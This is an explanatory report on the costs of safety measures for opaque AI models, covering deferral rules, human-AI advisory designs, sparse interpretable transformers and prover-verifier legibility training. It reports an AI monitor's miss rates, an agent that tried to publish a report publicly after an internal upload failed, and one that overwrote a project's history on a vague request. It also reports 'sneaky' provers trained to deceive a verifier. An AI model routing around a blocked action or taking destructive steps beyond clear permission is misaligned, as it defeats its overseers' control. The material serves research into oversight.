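About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one model certified. The system kept these kidneys even though they were harder than the ones it deferred. Even XGBoost got only about 66% of them right, compared with 70% of the deferred kidneys. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of the single-certified kidneys may be more random, while the deferred ones may follow patterns that only a more complex model can pick up.

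The combined system would also have flagged fewer of the kidneys that might have been saved. The test set included 2,738 kidneys that agencies had discarded despite acceptable quality scores. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for placement out of order, and the combined system would have flagged 1,920.

An agency could decline to act when only one model certifies an action, because it knows which models certified the action before it acts. This stricter rule has a tax of only 3.1% relative to XGBoost, but it defers 20.6% of kidneys, all of which XGBoost decides. A deferring system's tax is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of cases it deferred and who or what decided them.

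Shortening the rule set involves a similar trade-off. With seven forest rules instead of 80, the system deferred 10.8% of kidneys and cost about 8% more than XGBoost. Seven rules are much easier to check, so an agency with good reviewers might prefer that version.

### Deferral on other data

The share of cases a rule has to pass on varies a lot between datasets. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), one or two short rules could take over most cases on some datasets without losing accuracy. On others, such as one about police stop-and-frisk searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules took more cases.

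*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees in sequence. Each leaf either makes a prediction or passes the case to the next tree, and the last tree can pass it to XGBoost. Training searches for trees with a low total of errors, penalties for each split and penalties for each case that reaches XGBoost. Raising the XGBoost penalty makes the trees decide more cases.

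With at most 25% of cases deferred, this method got 90.99% right on data from California, compared with 91.01% for XGBoost and 88.93% for a single tree. On the FICO credit data, it gained almost nothing over the single tree, which was already within a point of XGBoost. Deferring about 40% of cases brought its accuracy within 2 points of XGBoost's on all 25 datasets. On the phishing data, though, XGBoost has an error rate of only 2.7%, so losing 2 points of accuracy would mean about 75% more errors.

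### If people took the deferred kidneys

The kidney study contains no decisions by human reviewers, but its averages allow a rough calculation of how much the reviewers matter. If they made no mistakes on the deferred kidneys, the whole system's loss would be about 1% lower than XGBoost's. If their mistakes caused an average loss of 0.30 per kidney, compared with 0.20 for XGBoost, the system's loss would be about 14% higher.

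To replace this range with a measurement, researchers would have to have reviewers decide on the deferred kidneys, then score those decisions with the same two costs. They would also have to count staff time and delay, and record whether reviewers saw XGBoost's output and how often they followed it.

Past decisions are a poor substitute. Pollack and colleagues excluded donors whose records showed any placement out of order, so their data contain no known examples of people choosing to depart from the order. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. In 2024, organ agencies used their discretion to go out of order for 22.6% of American transplants from deceased donors. The study looked at 4,313 pairs of kidneys from the same donor, in which one kidney went to a patient in order and the other went out of order. Neither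 the quality of the organs nor the timing appeared to explain the agencies' decisions. The study covers only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many the practice saved from being discarded, but it gives little reason to treat what agencies did as the correct answer.

These figures have a related weakness, because they count a decision as right if it fits what patients and their doctors accepted in the past. Pollack and colleagues had a language-model agent compare the 113 contributing rules with medical research. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight has certain kidneys offered out of order because of very high creatinine, although recent studies suggest that the kind of injury this indicates need not shorten the life of a transplant. Doctors haven't checked these proposals. If an agency adopted them all, the share of kidneys that rules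 could settle would fall from 93.5% to 81.0%. The reviewers would have about three times as many cases, and their performance would affect the total far more.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous actions

A safety measure doesn't have to apply to every action. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that developers could reserve very expensive, very safe systems for the small share of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If a share f of actions costs m times as much as usual, the total cost relative to the baseline is

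(1 − f) + fm = 1 + f(m − 1)

Paying 100 times as much for 0.1% of actions therefore adds 9.9%. The same treatment for every action would multiply the bill by 100.

Gooen wants the safest system to get the most dangerous cases. In the kidney system, by contrast, the opaque model gets the cases that the legible rules can't settle. If the most dangerous cases are also the hardest, deferring by difficulty gives the opaque model decision authority where a mistake does the most harm. A bank that sends unclear files to its network might first set aside the largest loans for a person to decide.

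The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on f, the share of calls the rule passes on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. If the rule passed on all of those, and each cost 100 times as much to decide, the total cost of deciding would rise by 79%. Some of these calls may not be dangerous, since even an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The count could also miss a harmful series of individually harmless calls, because a language model judged each call separately.

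The share of actions that the system flags, f, includes false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a language model that checks its coding agent's actions before they run. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but the two checks together missed 17% of dangerous actions, a figure based on only 52 real cases.

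Suppose that 0.1% of actions are dangerous and that these rates hold. With both checks, the system flags about 0.48% of actions, and more than four-fifths of those are harmless. If each flagged action costs 100 times as much to handle, the total cost rises by about 48%, rather than the 10% it would rise if only the dangerous actions were flagged. That excludes the cost of the checks themselves. With the fast check alone, the added cost is about 850%. A treatment that costs only 10 times as much would add about 4% with both checks, so the idea still works for moderately expensive measures.

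The missed cases are a bigger problem because they get no extra protection. In one kind of miss, a user asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's history. The checking model usually identified such an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the vague request as permission. Anthropic reports that the check caught 89% of planted commands in a later test, far more than human testers did, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

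Recognition can also get worse in a new setting. Li, Tunç and colleagues (2025), in *Improving deceased donor kidney utilization*, trained a random forest on ten facts about each kidney to predict which ones would go unused. It caught 69% of them in ordinary cross-validation, but 43% at organ agencies whose kidneys it hadn't trained on. A developer who relied on the ordinary cross-validation would have expected it to miss 31% of unused kidneys at a new agency, when it actually missed 57%.

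The component that sorts the actions also holds decision authority, because an action it passes as ordinary never reaches the safer system. This component is a legible rule in the kidney study and another opaque model in Anthropic's coding agent.

Gooen's other suggestion avoids some of this by designing the work so that critical actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already do this when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. If only one short program can make payments, nobody has to recognise payments among thousands of other actions.

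The designers do have to close the other routes. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check stopped it, but a gate on the internal drive alone would not have. Running the agent in an isolated environment blocks such workarounds, though Anthropic describes this as high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration. This development tax grows with the number of things the agent is supposed to do.

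## What is lost when an opaque model only advises a person?

A person who gets advice from a model usually decides better than a person without it. But if the model is more accurate than the person, the pair usually does worse than the model alone, and that shortfall is the safety tax of an advisory role. If the person is more accurate, the pair often does better than either alone, and the tax is negative. The kidney study could not test this with people because it used XGBoost in place of human reviewers, but researchers have tested real people in hundreds of other experiments.

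### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, a model alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, much like the bank's loan officer.

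People with a model did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, so a g of −0.23 means 0.23 standard deviations worse.

The safety tax is always measured against the model alone, so the −0.23 isn't quite the tax. In the subgroup of experiments where the model was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, which measures the tax directly. In experiments where the person was better alone, the pair beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations, so it beat the model by even more.

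One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and a model that was 73% accurate on each task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the model. The tax was 4 points, or about 15% more errors than the model made alone. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model, so the pair made 63% fewer errors than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model, which fits both results.

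The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, the confidence interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Creative work may be easier to share because it often combines a few choices that need insight with a lot of routine work.

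These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly predate current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some reason to expect improvement. But the same team's newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and again finds a loss. The pair did worse than the better of the person and the model by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

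The newer figure has weaknesses too. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and publication takes time, so few of the experiments can have used models released in 2026. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the model performed alone. The others can show that a model helps people, but not how much accuracy is lost by keeping people in charge.

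### Underweighting and double counting

The most detailed evidence on why people waste good advice comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without a neural network's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

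The network agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.85. An ideal combination of the network's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. The advice moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the network's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the network never saw, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the panel's answers.

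The zero average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Advice helped when the network was confident that a condition was absent, and it hurt when the network was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the network) + d × log(odds from the person's own reading)

An ideal reasoner sets b and d to 1 and counts only the part of the network's evidence that is new. A person relies too much on the network when b is above d, and too little when b is below d. The radiologists relied on it too little and treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

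Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, or 33%. The network reports evidence that multiplies the odds by 3. If that evidence comes from something she missed, the correct answer is 3 to 2, or 60%. If it comes only from the shadow she already counted, the correct answer is still 33%.

If she assumes the evidence is new and gives it full weight, she says 60% in both cases and treats a patient she should have left alone whenever the evidence was shared. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and says 46% in both cases. That is below the 50% threshold for treatment, so she misses the disease whenever the network's evidence was new. No single weight works, because the right weight depends on how much the two readings overlap, and she can't determine that from the network's score.

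Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make advice harmful, but underweighting alone can't, because the person still moves in the right direction, just too little. Urging radiologists to trust the network more, as a remedy for underweighting, would make the double counting worse.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment with more findings per X-ray and a simpler measure, and found a small improvement in accuracy, from 90.09% to 90.61%, or about 5% fewer errors. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more. Among radiologists of similar skill, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more.

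People can underweight a model's advice for different reasons. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, described a similar experiment with fact-checkers. They sometimes overrode a model that was 95% confident, and did worse than the model would have done alone. The fact-checkers mostly overrated their own information, while the radiologists judged theirs about right but underrated the network.

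Explanations of the model's output haven't reliably fixed the problem. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that explanations were associated with gains when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they didn't. The bank could give its officers this feedback, but it would have to wait months to learn who repaid, and it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

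Another option is to design the model to work with a person. Moehring suggests training models on information that people aren't already using, which removes the overlap. According to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a slightly weaker model of this kind could produce better joint decisions than the strongest one. Less would then be lost by limiting the model to advice, and the person would still make the decision.

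Agarwal and colleagues calculate from their own data that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the network or to the network without a radiologist. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar also called for separate roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) publicised. Separating the roles would reduce the safety tax, but partly by giving the opaque model decision authority over some patients, which an advisory design is supposed to prevent.

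### Why no fixed rule for combining opinions is safe

Better reasoning by the person would not solve everything. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a fixed rule that turns the estimates of two estimators into a yes or no. Both estimators are calibrated, meaning that of all the applicants to whom one of them gives a 20% chance of default, 20% do default. They prove that every such rule will sometimes make more mistakes than the worse estimator, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

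Their proof gives a recipe for building bad cases. Here is one with 34 loan applicants, where the rule averages the two estimates and refuses anyone whose average is above 50%:

| Applicants | What happens | Officer's estimate of default | Network's estimate of default | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | default | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | repay | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 12 | repay | 0% | 20% | 10% |
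| 3 | default | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | repay | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 12 | repay | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Both estimators are calibrated. For example, the officer gives five people a 60% chance of default, and three of them default. Deciding alone, the officer makes five mistakes, wrongly refusing two people and wrongly approving three. The network also makes five. The averaging rule approves everyone and makes six mistakes. Following whichever estimator is more confident leads to the same six.

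A bank that had recorded both estimates alongside past outcomes could do far better. It would notice that applicants default whenever neither estimator is certain, and could then decide all 34 cases correctly. An estimator's calibration measures how often it is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other estimator disagrees. Similarly, a loan officer who sees a model's score but has no such records doesn't know how often the score is right when the two of them disagree.

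The theorem has one exception. It's always safe to follow a calibrated estimator when it is completely certain. If the officer follows the network when the network's estimate is 0% and decides every other case, the mistakes in the example fall from five to three. Alternatively, the network could decide, and a person or a short rule could overrule it only when it is certainly wrong. That would lose little accuracy, but the network would have authority over every other case.

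The proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of mistakes. If the goal is a probability with low squared error, averaging the estimators never does worse than the worse one. So the theorem is a reason to test a combination on real cases before relying on it.

### Courts and child protection

In field studies, people often have information that the model lacks, and the results are more favourable to human discretion. But many of the tools are simple scores, so the studies are better evidence about advice than about opaque models.

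*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who see risk scores before deciding on release or sentencing. Most of these tools use old statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up nine factors. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who never saw the score. In a further analysis, the score alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did. Letting the score decide in that court would probably have made decisions worse.

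A stronger model could change this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which boosted trees, instead of judges, decided whether to release defendants before trial. This could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. That suggests a large safety tax for leaving the decision with judges, but the estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

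Some judges also override the algorithm better than others. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by paying attention to aggravating circumstances in the case reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time.

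Child protection is the best case for keeping people in charge. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

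Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated no more families than before, and they didn't just pick the children with the highest scores. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the history in one number let the workers concentrate on what had changed.

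Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, so the tax was probably negative. They couldn't test this directly because a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself was legally and practically impossible. The algorithm's developers also chose a logistic regression with several hundred possible inputs over boosted trees to save computing time. Nobody knows how well a stronger opaque model with access to the text of the allegation would have done compared with the teams.

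Discretion can also reduce unequal treatment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases passed on for investigation. The screeners' decisions narrowed it to 9%. In another study of child-welfare hotlines, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

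The effect can go the other way. After a bail reform in Kentucky set a default based on risk scores, judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. So average accuracy isn't enough to judge an advisory design. The bank would also have to check in which applicants' cases its officers overrode the network.

### When a tax of zero means the model is deciding

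For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy tax of an advisory role depends on only two quantities. Let r be the share of cases in which the person overrides the model, and v the share of those overrides in which the model was wrong. Every justified override removes a mistake and every unjustified one adds a mistake, so

tax = r(1 − 2v)

Suppose the bank's network is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 applications. One officer never overrides it. Another overrides it 1,000 times and is right half the time, which removes 500 mistakes and adds 500. Both end up with 1,000 mistakes and a measured tax of zero. The measured tax therefore doesn't show whether an officer is deciding cases, as the second is, or has only formal authority, like the first.

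The tax can therefore disappear because people have become better at using advice or because they have stopped deciding. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year with an AI tool, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have got used to agreeing with it. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but can't show which explanation is right.

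Athey and colleagues argued that people have less reason to investigate as the AI improves. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that employers then have to pay more to motivate a careful review. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions after receiving advice. The advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have been worth doing for the patient. In their model, this can happen only if the patient could be in any of at least three conditions, so it can't happen when the only question is whether one disease is present.

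The override rate alone can't show who is deciding, because frequent agreement may only mean that the advice is good. To find out, the bank could record the officer's decision before showing the network's output. If the two disagree on 8% of files and the officer keeps the original decision on 1% of all files, the officer gave way in seven of every eight disagreements. The rate of independent override, which is the share of disagreements in which the person's own decision stands, is 12.5%.

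Reports of an advisory design's safety tax should also give the rate at which people override the opaque model. If the tax is low and people almost never override it, the model has most of the real authority. A high override rate isn't automatically good, because the fact-checkers who overrode a model that was 95% confident were independent but often wrong. Where outcomes are available, the share of overrides that were correct distinguishes good judgement from stubbornness.

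Lee and colleagues tested whether admissions officers decided independently of a model, without asking them for a decision before they saw its score. They built two equally accurate models of college admissions and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The two models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across 19,545 applications, a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers weren't handing their decisions to the model, but this result can't show whether they were right to give the score so little weight.

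### Time and delay

The tax includes people's time and pay as well as lost accuracy. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists took 2.79 minutes per patient on average, which is 465 hours for 10,000 patients. The researchers paid $7.50 to $13.00 per case, which would come to $75,000 to $130,000 for that many patients, and they treat an additional prediction from the network as free. If the network could safely decide alone, nearly all of that money would be part of the tax.

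In this experiment, advice slowed the radiologists by 4%, or about seven seconds per patient. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance reduced reading time by 27%. Recording a first decision before the advice appears would add some time, although the bank could do this for only a random sample of files.

Delay is harder to attribute to the person. In the hospital system, the average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the tool arrived, while the number of scans rose by 16%. Some of those hours go to performing the scan, which would take as long if the model decided. The tool also moves scans with suspected clots to the top of the radiologists' queue, so the most urgent patients wait less time for human review. In the Colorado county, most reports wait for a team meeting on the next weekday morning, so one that arrives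 on a Friday evening may wait until Monday. A score could be ready within minutes, but it would leave out what the caller had just said.

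## What does it cost to make a language model itself readable?

Keeping an opaque model out of the decision wastes some of its ability. Developers could avoid that waste by making the model itself readable, so that it could make decisions as a legible component. For language models, the extra computation and lost accuracy depend on what people get to read. Making the internal calculations readable currently takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Readable answers can come with almost no loss of accuracy, and readable reasoning takes some extra computation, but neither lets a person predict what the model will do next.

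Suppose the bank's language model rejects a loan application. An auditor could read the calculations behind the rejection, a written justification for it, or the notes the model produced while working on the application. Only the calculations are certain to contain whatever caused the rejection.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Their weights are learned numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has many connections and contributes to unrelated tasks, which makes the network very hard to follow.

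In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, the model has less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

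The researchers then looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that minimised

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how heavily size counts. The algorithm removes a node by fixing it at its average value, so that it no longer carries information about the text at hand. Gao and colleagues usually compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They also checked that the circuits were really doing the work. The network could still do a task with every node outside the circuit fixed, and it did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

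The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text, where the type determines the closing mark.

The circuit one model uses to close Python lists is legible in the strict sense, because people read its mechanism and predicted its behaviour before they saw it. To choose between one closing bracket and two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this method. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average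 until the model closes it only once. Both errors occurred, and the long lists also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Even here, the reading was slow. Gao and colleagues fully described only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing in advance which task to look for.

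### The price of sparse weights

When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Circuits shrink and predictions improve if the network grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same. A developer can therefore recover lost capability by using a larger network, which makes the tax mainly one of extra computation.

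Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. On Leike's measure, this is a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. If a dense model could assess a loan application for one cent, the sparse model would cost one to ten dollars. Better software and training methods could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with zeros scattered through them will probably never come close to dense networks in efficiency.

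Money alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even ten million weights would take a person 116 days to read at one per second without a break.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), examined how much of a sparse model people can understand one weight at a time. The researchers switched off single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing the places where the weight seemed to matter. To test a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function applied. A function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight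 everywhere else recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a function that applied everywhere would recover all the lost performance without explaining where the weight matters.

For one weight in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the best description was the Python keywords "import" and "from", and restoring the weight at those two words recovered all the lost performance. After retesting on ten fresh samples of text, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted 15.0% of that model's nonzero weights as reliably interpretable, and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The rates in two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable short description.

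The true share may be higher, because a short Python function can't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. An auditor who learns that a weight matters whenever a letter mentions a salary still doesn't know whether the weight makes approval more or less likely.

An approach that takes fewer resources leaves the dense model in place and trains a sparse one to imitate its internal calculations. Gao and colleagues connected the two models with "bridges" that translate each layer's state in one into the corresponding state in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second experiment, on Python's colons and line breaks, had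 a weaker effect. The sparse copy might help people study the dense model, but the dense model would still make the decisions. Rudin's objection to explanations from a second model therefore applies here too, although matching each layer is a stricter test than matching outputs.

### Language models built on named concepts

Concept bottleneck models for images pass their predictions through concepts that people recognise, and the company Guide Labs has built language models on the same principle. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module of concepts that every prediction must pass through. A user can then break down any word the model writes into contributions from named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) adds that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The bank could use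 this to suppress a concept such as the applicant's nationality, if the model has one.

The reported loss of capability is small or zero. Ismail and colleagues say they reached 8 billion parameters "without sacrificing performance". Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says the model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. In its summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs disputes that interpretability is a tax, because capability and interpretability both improved as the company scaled its models over three orders of magnitude of computation.

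However, improvement with scale doesn't rule out a tax. Suppose that opaque models of three sizes score 60%, 70% and 80% on some test, and concept models of the same sizes score 57%, 67% and 77%. The concept models improve at every step but stay 3 points behind. Comparing Steerling-8B with other developers' models doesn't settle the question either, since those models differ in their data and training as well as in their readability. To isolate the tax, a developer would train the same network on the same data with and without the concept module. Earlier work also suggests that a strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy. The full technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), notes that researchers relaxed the bottleneck in a 2022 design to recover accuracy.

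The bigger difficulty is that named concepts give people better ways to inspect and adjust the model but don't make its next decision predictable. The technical report describes a vocabulary of more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier designs of this kind had, and a goal of reaching millions. A list that long is no easier to keep in mind than an additive model with hundreds of curves. An auditor could look up the few concepts that contributed most to a single word, but would have to repeat this for hundreds of words to cover a letter refusing a loan. As with the concepts for X-rays, an opaque network also determines how strongly each concept is present.

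### Training for answers that people can check

A readable answer is a much more modest goal than a readable model. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it, and people could check a language model's solution in the same way even if the model stays opaque.

Training a model only to be right can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded them only for correct answers. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Paid checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling good solutions from bad ones.

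To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one, often with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, that estimates whether each solution is correct. The training alternates between them:

- The verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions that earlier provers wrote.
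- The prover then practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

Ideally, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct (completeness), and no prover of the same type can get it to accept a wrong one (soundness). Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors. The human checkers also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier.

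By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems, though still fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness, so the legible prover made twice as many mistakes. The size of that gap is now mostly of historical interest, because current models solve grade-school problems easily.

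The effect of the verifier's size may stay relevant for longer. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. If people face a similar limit, this kind of training will work less well as models get further ahead of the people who check them.

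### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee argue that the tax arises because one model has to learn to solve problems correctly and to make its solutions checkable at the same time. They first train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A separate translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's final answer. They also train another version of the translator to write convincing arguments for wrong answers, so that the verifier learns to spot them.

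On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, a difference of about one problem. The translation had the same answer as the original in 99.8% of cases. A model that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3% right.

The separation removes the accuracy tax in this experiment, but Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024. They suggest that their version of the ordinary game may have done badly partly because the model had to write its proof without reasoning first, so separating the tasks may not explain the whole difference. They also observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check them more easily. The method also requires more computation, because a second model has to rewrite every solution.

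The translation is "faithful" only in the sense that it reaches the same answer. The solver may have guessed the answer or recognised the problem from its training data, and the translator can still produce a clean derivation. In mathematics this is harmless, because a valid derivation proves the answer however the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say that legibility lets people verify a solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned.

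A loan refusal is different. Suppose the solver refuses an applicant because of a postcode, and the translator writes that the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. Even if the income figures were accurate and the argument sensible, the bank wouldn't learn about the postcode, and it couldn't predict whether the solver would refuse the next applicant with the same income.

### The monitorability tax

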